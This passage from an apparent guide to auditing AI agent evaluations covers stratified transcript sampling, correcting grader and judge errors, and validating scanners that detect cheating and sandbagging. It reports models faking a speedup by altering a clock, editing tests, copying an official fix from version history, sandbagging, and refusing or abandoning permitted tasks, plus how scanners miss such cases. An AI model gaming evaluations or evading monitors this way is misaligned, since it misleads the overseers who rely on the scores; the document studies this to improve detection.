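The standard error combines the uncertainty from each stratum. If a stratum makes up a share *W* of all attempts, and readers found a share *p* of errors in *n* of its *N* transcripts, it contributes

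*W*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)

to the squared standard error. The factor 1 − *n*/*N* reflects the fact that transcripts already read are no longer uncertain. In the example,

√(0.3² × 250/300 × 0.16/49 + 0.7² × 650/700 × 0.0384/49) ≈ 0.0245

so the 95% interval is about 4.8 percentage points either side of 26.8%, from 22.0% to 31.6%.

Suppose two other teams audit the same evaluation. One reads only the 50 passes, the other reads only the 50 failures, and each corrects the score for the errors it finds.

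| What the team read | Corrected pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only | 24.0% | 19.9% to 27.0% |
| Failures only | 32.8% | 30.3% to 39.6% |
| Both | 26.8% | 22.0% to 31.6% |

The intervals of the two one-sided audits don't overlap. Each team sampled at random, judged every transcript correctly and calculated its interval properly (with the exact binomial method), yet one concludes that the model is worse than its score and the other that it is better. Reading more transcripts from the same strata would only make each team more certain of its own answer. Each interval covers the uncertainty from sampling within one stratum, but not the errors in the stratum that the team didn't read.

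In the audit that covered both strata, the interval for the corrected pass rate includes the recorded pass rate of 30%, so the audit doesn't show that the score was too high. The overall error rate of 8.8% has the same standard error as the corrected pass rate, because the same two strata contribute to both, and its interval runs from 4.0% to 13.6%. Evaluators can therefore be confident that many individual grades are wrong, but they don't know whether the errors raised or lowered the score.

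The corrected rate also depends heavily on the two false failures. One more false failure would raise it by 1.4 points, while one more false pass would lower it by only 0.6. Before publishing, it makes sense to have a second person check the transcripts with the largest weights, both those the readers cleared and those they rejected.

### When the interval is too narrow

The formula can make an estimate look more certain than it is. If 4% of the failures are false, a sample of 50 will contain no false failures about one time in eight. The estimated variance for the failures is then zero, as though the evaluators had read all 700. In that case they should use the upper limit for a clean sample, about 6% for 50 readings, from the section on dividing the reading time.

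*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* measured how often intervals with this kind of problem miss the true value. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from data that people had already rated in full, so they knew the true value. With 100 ratings for one question-answering system, divided among ten strata by automatic score, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 85.5% of the time. They suggest merging strata that have very few ratings, or collecting more ratings in those strata.

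Intervals were worse when the researchers used a pilot to decide how to divide the remaining ratings and then pooled the pilot ratings with the rest. With 250 ratings per system, the intervals contained the right answer 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Pooling also biased some estimates by up to 1.8 percentage points, because the pilot's results had affected their own weight. Fixing the quotas before starting keeps the calculation simple.

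If evaluators drew tasks first and then a few attempts at each, faults that affect a whole task make the readings less informative than the standard error formula assumes. In that case, evaluators can calculate the standard error from the variation between tasks instead. The formula also treats the 1,000 attempts as fixed, so a claim about how the model would do on other, similar tasks needs a wider interval.

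### Links between behaviour and success

Evaluators often want to know whether a behaviour is associated with success or failure. Suppose that in the same sample, the model ignores an error message in 10 of the 50 passes and 20 of the 50 failures.

| | Raw counts | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the behaviour | 10 | 60 |
| Failures with the behaviour | 20 | 280 |
| Success rate with the behaviour | 33.3% | 17.6% |
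| Success rate without it | 57.1% | 36.4% |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The raw counts nearly double the success rate of attempts with the behaviour, because half of the sample passed but only 30% of all attempts did. The odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the behaviour divided by the odds without it, is the same either way. Weighting multiplies both pass counts by 6 and both failure counts by 14, and these factors cancel out:

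(60 × 420) / (240 × 280) = (10 × 30) / (40 × 20) = 0.375

Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, where they recruit patients with a disease and people without it in whatever proportions are convenient.

The shares of passes (20%) and failures (40%) that show the behaviour don't need weights either, since each comes from a single stratum. Success rates, and the differences and ratios between them, do need weights.

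These figures use the recorded results. If the behaviour were editing the tests, the ten passes that show it might be the ten that the readers judged false. The success rate with the behaviour would then be zero instead of 17.6%, provided neither false failure showed it. So evaluators should calculate the link between a behaviour and success from the readers' verdicts where they have them.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large study of this kind from Princeton, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks. They had GPT-5 apply written criteria to 1,634 transcripts from three of these: AssistantBench (finding information on websites), SciCode (writing scientific programs) and CORE-Bench. They then compared attempts in which the model recovered from an error, or checked its own answer, with the other attempts. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated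 from the success rates of these groups.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Recovered from an error | 75.6% | 51.6% | 1.47 | 2.9 |
| AssistantBench | Checked its answer | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| SciCode | Recovered from an error | 48.3% | 31.4% | 1.54 | 2.0 |
| SciCode | Checked its answer | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 | 2.7 |
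| CORE-Bench | Recovered from an error | 28.8% | 9.7% | 2.97 | 3.8 |
| CORE-Bench | Checked its answer | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 | 1.2 |

The researchers scanned all the transcripts instead of sampling by result, so their success rates need no weights. The table also shows why an odds ratio, although it survives uneven sampling, is easy to misread. On AssistantBench, models that recovered from an error were about one and a half times as likely to succeed. Someone who took the odds ratio of 2.9 to mean "nearly three times as likely" would greatly overstate this. (The paper's own text puts the range for recovery at 1.5 to 4 times, but the highest ratio in its detailed results is 2.97.)

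The researchers defined success differently for each benchmark. Fewer than 10% of attempts at SciCode solved the whole task, so they counted any attempt that solved at least one part as a success. On AssistantBench they required a score of 0.75 and left out attempts in which the model declined to answer.

Kapoor and colleagues compared how often each fault appeared in failures and in successes. On CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in 62.8% of failures and 28.1% of successes. On SciCode, 97.7% of failures and 100% of successes contained a tool error, so someone who had read only the failures could easily have blamed the tools.

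On AssistantBench, an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser, affected 56.4% of failures and only 2.3% of successes. But this label applied only to attempts that ended without a final answer, which can hardly succeed, so much of the link comes from the definition.

The benefit of recovering from errors is also hard to interpret, because attempts without a recovery include both those where nothing went wrong and those where the model never got past its error. A more useful comparison would leave out attempts where nothing went wrong. The results also combine several models, and a stronger model may both check its work more often and succeed more often for other reasons. Kapoor and colleagues sometimes describe these links as causal, for example writing that agents that check their solutions "increase their likelihood of success". But they list as a limitation that they can't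 tell whether correcting a failure would have led to success. To find out, they would have had to replay attempts from the point of failure with the error corrected, which they couldn't afford.

They also checked some of GPT-5's labels by hand, and agreed with the labels on 87% of 49 flagged attempts on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% of 36 on τ-Bench Airline. Each check covered a single criterion. They checked only attempts that GPT-5 had flagged, because finding missed cases in long transcripts is much harder, so the checks don't measure how many cases GPT-5 missed.

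### Verification bias

Verification bias is medical researchers' name for the error that comes from checking only some results. For example, a man usually has a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test shows a high level of a protein called PSA, so doctors know little about cancer among men with low levels, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. If researchers judge the blood test only by the men who had biopsies, it appears to miss very few cancers.

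Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias and their authors hadn't recognised it. In a later review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% had it.

In an AI evaluation, the grader corresponds to the blood test and the reader's verdict to the biopsy. Two figures describe how good the grader is. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. Both come out wrong if evaluators use the raw counts from the example:

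| | Raw counts | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40/42 = 95% | 240/268 = 90% |
| Specificity | 48/58 = 83% | 672/732 = 92% |

Auditing only the passes would be even worse, because it would miss every real success that the grader had marked as a failure, and the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. For each test result, researchers take the proportions with and without the disease among the patients they checked, and use these to estimate the numbers among the patients they didn't check. With passes and failures as the test results, this is the same calculation as the weighting above.

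The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who didn't. This assumption can fail if doctors send a man with a low PSA for a biopsy because he has other symptoms. Evaluators can avoid this problem by drawing transcripts at random within each stratum.

Even a random sample gives imprecise error rates when it contains few errors. The medical simulation study that describes the PSA example found the usual corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, which correspond to false failures here. With two false failures in 50 readings, the 95% interval for their true share runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. Even if the number of false passes were known exactly, the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Evaluators who find so few false failures can report a corrected pass rate, but they can't say precisely how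 many good solutions the grader rejects.

### Correcting the scores of language model judges

Sensitivity and specificity matter because evaluators can use them to correct a score without reading a new sample. If the real success rate is *θ*, the sensitivity *q*₁ and the specificity *q*₀, the recorded pass rate is

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

The first term is the successes that the grader passes, and the second is the failures that it also passes. Solving for *θ* gives

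*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen introduced this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, and adds a method for choosing which answers people should label to measure the judge's errors.

With the weighted figures from the example, the formula gives 26.8% again. With the raw figures, it gives

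(0.30 + 0.828 − 1) / (0.828 + 0.952 − 1) ≈ 16.4%

This "corrected" rate is much further from the best estimate than the recorded 30% was. Using an unweighted sample to correct a rate can therefore make it less accurate.

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies errors, so if *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

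*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same estimate of a judge's errors can make the less accurate model appear more accurate. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but after the shared correction it appeared 33.0 points less accurate with one judge and 21.8 points less accurate with another. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

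The judges' raw scores were also wrong, putting Gemma about 12 points behind. The shared correction made the error worse because both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one judge, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The same formula with separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were then too wide to be useful, in one case from −64 to +53 points.

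### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with automatic labels for every item. In Fiedler's comparison, it gave the correct direction, with Gemma ahead, but overestimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

Suppose that a scanner examines all 1,000 attempts from the example and looks for wrong grades. It flags 75 of the 300 passes. Among the 50 passes that people read, it flagged 12 while the readers found 10 false ones. The scanner therefore flagged two too many in 50, which corresponds to 12 too many in 300. It also flagged 35 of the 700 failures, including three in the sample, where the readers found two. The corrected numbers are

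false passes: 75 + 6 × (10 − 12) = 63

false failures: 35 + 14 × (2 − 3) = 21

and the corrected pass rate is (300 − 63 + 21)/1000 = 25.8%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the scanner is poor, because the readers measure its average error and remove it. A good scanner makes the estimate more precise, because the remaining uncertainty comes only from transcripts on which the scanner and the readers disagree. If the scanner caught nine of the ten false passes and both false failures, with three false alarms among the passes and one among the failures, the interval would shrink from ±4.8 points to about ±3.4. Without the scanner, the evaluators would have to read roughly twice as many transcripts to get an interval that narrow.

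A bad scanner can make the interval wider. A refined version of the method therefore multiplies the scanner's labels by a factor that depends on how closely they match the readers' verdicts. If the two hardly match, the factor is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the readers' verdicts.

The example applies the method separately to passes and failures. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues developed this stratified form in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) because an automatic rater may be reliable on some kinds of answer and not on others. For instance, it might easily confirm a right answer from an encyclopaedia but struggle to show that another answer is wrong. They divided each dataset into up to ten strata by the rater's predictions. On a set of summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings combined with automatic ones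 gave about as much confidence as 600 human ratings alone. They note that the guarantee for their confidence intervals holds only for large samples, and that stratifying may not help if the strata don't separate different kinds of case.

Later work suggests that stratification alone can provide most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, corrections of this kind reduced the squared error by 5% to 38% on datasets of human preferences without stratification by score. With ten strata based on the same scores, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Fogliato and colleagues also found that, with stratified samples, a correction of this kind performed about as well as the simple weighted estimate.

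The correction added little because the strata already used the same information. In the example above, the strata depend only on whether an attempt passed, so the scanner adds new information. Evaluators who have already stratified by a scanner's labels can usually skip the correction and report the weighted average.

### What weights can't repair

An attempt that had no chance of being sampled can't be weighted. If evaluators read only passes, they don't learn how many of the 700 failures are false. The true pass rate could be anywhere from 24%, if none are, to 94%, if all are. The higher figure is implausible, but only knowledge from outside the sample can rule it out. Reading 50 randomly chosen failures would narrow the range far more than any calculation could.

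The same applies to smaller gaps, such as attempts that crashed before producing a transcript or tasks in a language none of the readers knows. Evaluators can limit their claim to the attempts they could have read, or give the result under the best and worst assumptions about the rest. If 20 of 1,000 attempts have no transcript, the two results differ by at most two percentage points, which may not matter.

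Nobody knows the inclusion probability of a transcript picked by hand. Suppose a reader in the example notices five more suspicious passes, and all of them are false. Adding them to the sample would make 15 false passes in 55 readings, and the estimate for all 300 would rise from 60 to about 82. It would rise because the reader picked out suspicious transcripts, not because false passes are more common. METR similarly warns that MALT, its collection of labelled transcripts, does not give a base rate.

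Hand-picked errors can still establish a minimum error rate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. Such errors are also a good reason to look for a common cause. If all five suspicious passes exploit the same loophole, evaluators can search every transcript for it and count the affected passes instead of estimating their number.

### Excluding, regrading or rerunning

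A weighted estimate corrects the overall score without identifying the other wrong grades. When evaluators do find a fault that they can trace to particular attempts, they have three ways to deal with it:

| Treatment | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the attempts | Nobody can repair the task, or its answer has leaked | The remaining tasks may be easier, or of a different kind |
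| Regrade the stored work | Only the grader was wrong | The stored work can't show what the model would have done in other conditions |
| Rerun the attempts | A broken tool, a refusal or a loophole affected what the model did | It costs more, and extra attempts give extra chances to pass |

Regrading the wrong grades and excluding them may give nearly the same score. If evaluators could find all 88 wrong grades in the example, regrading them would give 26.8%, and excluding them would leave 240 passes in 912 attempts, or 26.3%. The two results are close only because false passes and false failures partly cancel out. With 60 false passes and no false failures, regrading would give 24.0%, and excluding would leave 240 passes in 940 attempts, or 25.5%.

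A failure should be regraded as a pass only if the model's work was acceptable. A tool crash makes a failure false, but it doesn't make the attempt a success. Suppose one of the two false failures in the example had been a crash that stopped the model halfway. Fourteen of the estimated 268 successes would then be undecided. The corrected pass rate would lie between 25.4% and 26.8%, and only a rerun could narrow that range.

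Evaluators have to apply the same treatment to every model. If two models each pass 45 of 100 tasks and both fail the same ten broken ones, excluding the broken tasks for only one model raises its score to 45/90, or 50%, and makes it appear to lead by five points. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results of a τ-Bench Airline agent for all the models because its instructions contained test tasks, even though they had already spent about $1,000 on those runs.

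The error rates, however, should be estimated separately for each model, as Fiedler's comparison shows. Suppose two models both have recorded pass rates of 30%, but 20% of one model's passes are false and 2% of the other's are. Correcting each model for its own false passes gives 24.0% and 29.4%. Using the average rate of 11% for both would give 26.7% for each and hide the difference.

Separate samples take more reading, and the difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score. With 50 passes and 50 failures from each model, and standard errors like those in the example, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Two models would have to differ by about seven points before readers could be reasonably sure which was better. Drawing the same tasks for both models can reduce this uncertainty, because some of the errors then affect both scores alike.

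A method that estimates individual scores more precisely can still be worse at ranking models. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, dividing the ratings unevenly gave more precise scores than proportional sampling for 13 of 19 systems, but it identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. Evaluators who want to choose a model should test how often their sampling plan identifies the best one.

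### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for language model judges asks researchers to state whether a score is corrected and how, to explain what uncertainty their intervals cover, and to give the judge's error rates for each model. He adds that when these figures look bad, researchers should weaken their claim instead of switching to whichever method gives the most favourable result. Much of this applies to transcript reading too. A report on a corrected score should include:

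- the recorded score next to the corrected one, with the definition of a wrong grade
- the number of attempts, readings and errors in each stratum, separately for each model
- how the evaluators drew the transcripts, and whether they fixed the numbers in advance
- the interval, and whether it covers only the choice of transcripts or also the choice of tasks
- which attempts had no chance of selection
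- whether the evaluators excluded, regraded or reran faulty attempts, and confirmation that they did the same for every model
- errors that readers found outside the random sample, listed separately.

A report of the example could read: "The recorded pass rate was 30.0% (300 of 1,000 attempts). We read 50 randomly chosen passes and 50 randomly chosen failures, having fixed both numbers beforehand, and found 10 false passes and 2 false failures. The corrected pass rate is 26.8%. Its 95% interval, which reflects uncertainty from the choice of transcripts, is 22% to 32%." With these counts, anyone can recalculate the corrected rate or work out what it would have been if the evaluators had read only passes or only failures.

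## Testing an automated transcript scanner on a stratified sample

Even a well-planned sample leaves most transcripts unread. A scanner can examine all of them, which is why CAISI used one to search for cheating. In some evaluations, the transcripts for a single task are too long for anyone to read in full. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that runs can use 100 million to a billion tokens per task.

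But scanners sometimes miss things a person would notice. METR describes a model that had to speed up a program and instead altered the clock, so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. A scanner based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a cheating score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that the model hadn't tampered with any timers. Evaluators therefore have to compare a scanner's labels with people's labels before relying on the scanner.

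### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really show the behaviour. Recall is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags, which the previous section called sensitivity. Suppose 20 transcripts contain cheating and a scanner flags 30 transcripts, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

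F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the scanner makes no mistakes.

Simple agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a scanner. If only 2% of transcripts contain cheating, a scanner that never flags anything will match 98% of the labels. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the documentation for the scanning tool Inspect Scout, describes a running percentage of matching labels and calls the comparison a "rough heuristic" for judging changes to a scanner's prompt.

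### Choosing transcripts for validation

Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner first and then drawing a stratified sample from its results for people to label. They suggest several kinds of strata:

- **Outcome.** A scanner may recognise a clumsy attempt to cheat that failed but miss a skilful one that passed, so the sample needs both passes and failures.
- **Confidence.** Mistakes are likely where the scanner was unsure or its score was close to the cut-off for a flag.
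- **Category.** A scanner can be reliable for one label and poor for another. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had engineers check a scanner's flags on software tasks. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of those flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.
- **No detection.** Leaving out the transcripts that the scanner didn't flag would cause verification bias and make its recall appear to be 100%.

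The confidence stratum can be nearly empty. METR found that most of the scanners it tested rarely gave a score between 0 and 10. In that case, evaluators can instead use transcripts on which two scanners disagree.

Since these strata have different sampling rates, the results need the weights from the previous section. Another solution is to calculate accuracy only from a randomly chosen part of the sample. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people checked 293 randomly chosen records that an AI agent had labelled, plus 35 with low-confidence labels. The study estimated the agent's precision (95.9%) and recall (83.9%) from the 293 random records only.

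People should label the sample without seeing the scanner's answers. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, used this method to check 90 of its 1,400 labels, with two people independently reviewing each task. The sample included extra tasks that the audit had marked as inconsistent. The review changed two labels, both on tasks wrongly marked as inconsistent, and found no errors among 40 tasks marked as consistent. An error rate of about 7% could still produce that result, and the paper says its result doesn't bound the error rate of the full audit.

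### The Cybench refusal scanner

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on Cybench. They ran each of its 40 tasks ten times, for 400 attempts. The scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the model had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway.

To find out how common this was, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but models refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words. (The model in UK AISI's study that repeated one stock sentence was a much easier target.) They then built a scanner in which a language model reads the whole transcript and chooses one of four categories:

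| Category | What the model did |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Made an earnest attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | Refused at some point but made meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoided the task without explicitly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Kept refusing and never attempted the task |

They first tried the scanner on 10 transcripts, then on 20. It sometimes started doing the cybersecurity task itself instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make the scanner's job clearer.

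A researcher then labelled a validation set by hand. On 400 samples, the scanner's F1 score was 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. That means four wrong categories. If the F1 score treats refusals as the cases to find, as is usual, only one mistake confused a refusal with a non-refusal. An F1 score of 0.998 with one mistake also implies that at least 200 of the 400 samples contained refusals. (The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes these results to Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model achieved them.)

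The validation also showed that the definitions didn't cover models that abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues added these cases to "indirect refusal" and ran the scanner on the validation set again. The label makes sense if the claims were false, but a model that correctly reports a broken environment could now get it too. A fresh sample would have been better for the second test, which is weaker evidence than the first because they had changed the definition after seeing the scanner's results on the same transcripts.

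They decided to label 25% of their transcripts, citing METR's practice, but they list how large a validation set should be as an open question. A fixed percentage is probably the wrong rule, because the uncertainty in recall depends on the number of true cases. If a scanner catches 8 of 10 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 44% to 97%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases. If 10% of transcripts contain the behaviour, finding that many by random sampling requires reading about 1,000 transcripts.

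### METR's MALT dataset

METR released MALT in October 2025 because it had no reliable set of labelled transcripts for testing its own scanners. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models and 403 tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts.

| Type of transcript | Number | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Problem behaviour that occurred naturally | 171 | Yes |
| Problem behaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
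| Confirmed harmless | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No |

METR expects the labels on 6% of the transcripts in the last group, about 490, to be wrong. That is nearly three times the number of natural examples, so METR tested its scanners only on the reviewed transcripts.

METR found natural examples of cheating by looking at anomalous scores, searching for keywords and using models to flag suspicious transcripts. MALT therefore lacks cases that all these methods missed, so scanners probably have higher recall on it than they would in a new evaluation. METR also warns that, because of this selection, the label frequencies aren't base rates. About 62% of the reviewed transcripts show problem behaviour, mostly because METR told the model to misbehave. By comparison, METR had found cheating in 0.7% of o3's attempts at its HCAST tasks.

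METR set the cut-off so that a scanner would flag 5% of harmless transcripts, roughly as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. At that cut-off, the best scanners caught 80% to 90% of the problem cases. In METR's more detailed results, the figures were 87% for cheating and 78% for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

The sandbagging result is weaker evidence about real evaluations, because METR had prompted models to sandbag in nearly all the examples and many were obvious. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the scanner made little difference to how well it detected cheating, which leaves traces in the code, but made it detect less sandbagging. METR thinks real sandbagging may be impossible to recognise from a single transcript, since it could look just like the work of a weaker model.

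### Why balanced samples flatter a scanner

Suppose a scanner flags 85% of the transcripts that contain cheating and 5% of those that don't, which is close to METR's results. Its precision depends on how common cheating is:

| Share of transcripts with cheating | Correct flags per 1,000 transcripts | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 85 | 45 | 65% |
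| 2% | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| 0.5% | about 4 | about 50 | 8% |

In general, if the base rate is *p*, the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The scanner has a precision of 94% on a balanced test set. In an evaluation where 2% of attempts involve cheating, about three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. Even the Cybench scanner could have this problem. If its one error was a false alarm among 150 transcripts without refusals, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong in a new set where only 2% of transcripts contain refusals.

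A scanner with 26% precision is still very useful for finding cheating. People who read its 66 flagged transcripts will find 17 of the 20 cases, while 66 random transcripts would contain only one or two. But the scanner flags 6.6% of transcripts, more than three times the true base rate, so evaluators shouldn't report that figure as the rate of cheating.

Recall is much harder to measure in this example. The scanner caught 17 of 20 cases, so its true recall is 85%, and the three it missed are among 934 unflagged transcripts. If people read all the flagged transcripts and 25 random unflagged ones, they will miss all three cases about 92% of the time and estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, it represents about 37 transcripts, and the estimate falls to 17/(17 + 37), or about 31%.

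Stratifying by the scanner's confidence can help people find cases it missed. If two of the three missed cases are among the 60 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores, people can find both by reading those 60. They still need to read a random sample of the rest, because a scanner can miss an obvious case with full confidence, as the altered clock example shows.

### A test of four scanners for benchmark flaws

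In July 2026, Mohl and colleagues published a test that followed much of this advice. They wrote scanners for four kinds of flaw and ran each with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and they weighted the results by inclusion probability. People made 742 checks in total.

| Flaw | Confirmed cases in the sample | Recall, GPT-5.4 / Sonnet 4.6 | Precision, GPT-5.4 / Sonnet 4.6 | F1, GPT-5.4 / Sonnet 4.6 |
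|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model could see the answer | 62 | 70% / 42% | 39% / 62% | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| The model could pass by guessing | 19 | 93% / 44% | 62% / 69% | 0.74 / 0.54 |
| The required answer format was unclear | 20 | 25% / 45% | 37% / 31% | 0.30 / 0.37 |
| Tools didn't work | 10 | 74% / 17% | 16% / 12% | 0.27 / 0.14 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 sampled cases of unclear answer formats, an unweighted recall of 70%. Weighting lowers this to 25%, because the six missed cases came from the unflagged transcripts, and people had read a much smaller share of those.

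These results may still be too favourable, because the people checking the transcripts could see the scanners' output. The figures for broken tools are also very uncertain because they depend on only ten cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's recall runs from 42% to 100%.

Many of the mistakes were specific to one benchmark. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software packages for the model being tested to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a tool failure. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 treated ordinary messages from the simulated customer as leaked answers. The developers hadn't used any conversations of this kind when they wrote the scanners. Evaluators should therefore validate a scanner again when they use it on a new benchmark.

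Counting a transcript as flagged if either of the two models flagged it raised recall for unclear answer formats to 61%, with a precision of 30%. Running the same model twice would probably have helped less, since repeated runs of GPT-5.4 mostly agreed.

The scanners did find serious flaws. In one attempt at SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments. A scan with no confirmed cases can also be informative if evaluators allow for what the scanner misses. Ruling out a rate of 5% usually takes 59 transcripts with no cases found. Mohl and colleagues raise that number to about 75 for human readers who catch 80% of cases, and to about 120 for a scanner that catches half, provided people check every flag.

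### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

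| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of flagged tasks | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated, and a researcher made the final decision | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. But both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they measure the filter's precision but not its recall. If 10% of the other 445 tasks were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark.

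If OpenAI had also reviewed 50 of the 445 unflagged tasks, chosen at random, and found none broken, it could have been 95% confident that no more than about 26 of the 445 were broken. Mixing those 50 in with the flagged tasks would also have shown how often the engineers called an unflagged task broken.

Dan and colleagues later reviewed the whole benchmark and repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. Of these, 212 (29% of the benchmark) had faults like those OpenAI looked for, such as unstated requirements and weak tests. The main problem in another 247 was the grading software or the environment, and the remaining 21 had miscellaneous problems, so the 66% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure. The 29% supports OpenAI's estimate, although the two lists may contain different tasks.

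The same review shows that checking only flagged tasks can miss problems. Two AI-assisted audits had flagged 200 tasks, but a final pass over the whole set added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 tasks, most of which neither audit had flagged.

Weak tests may be more common than either review found. OpenAI's engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but the method for writing stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks. In Gabor's *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an audit of 100 random tasks, lenient tests were the most common problem. Reviewers who read a task may not notice that its tests are weak until someone writes a wrong solution that passes them.

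*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of an automated audit. One compared the audit's findings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the list of tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired. Precision was 57.1% and recall was 71.4%. The audit had helped to produce that list, so a fault that both it and the maintainers overlooked didn't count as a miss.

The second test avoided this problem because reviewers read every task in the sample, whether or not the audit had flagged it. The sample was 34 random tasks from Harbor-Index, which collects tasks from many benchmarks. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the audit's 14 flags and found three faults it had missed, including a grader whose result could change between runs. If each missed fault affected a different task, the audit's recall was 12/15, or 80%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 96%.
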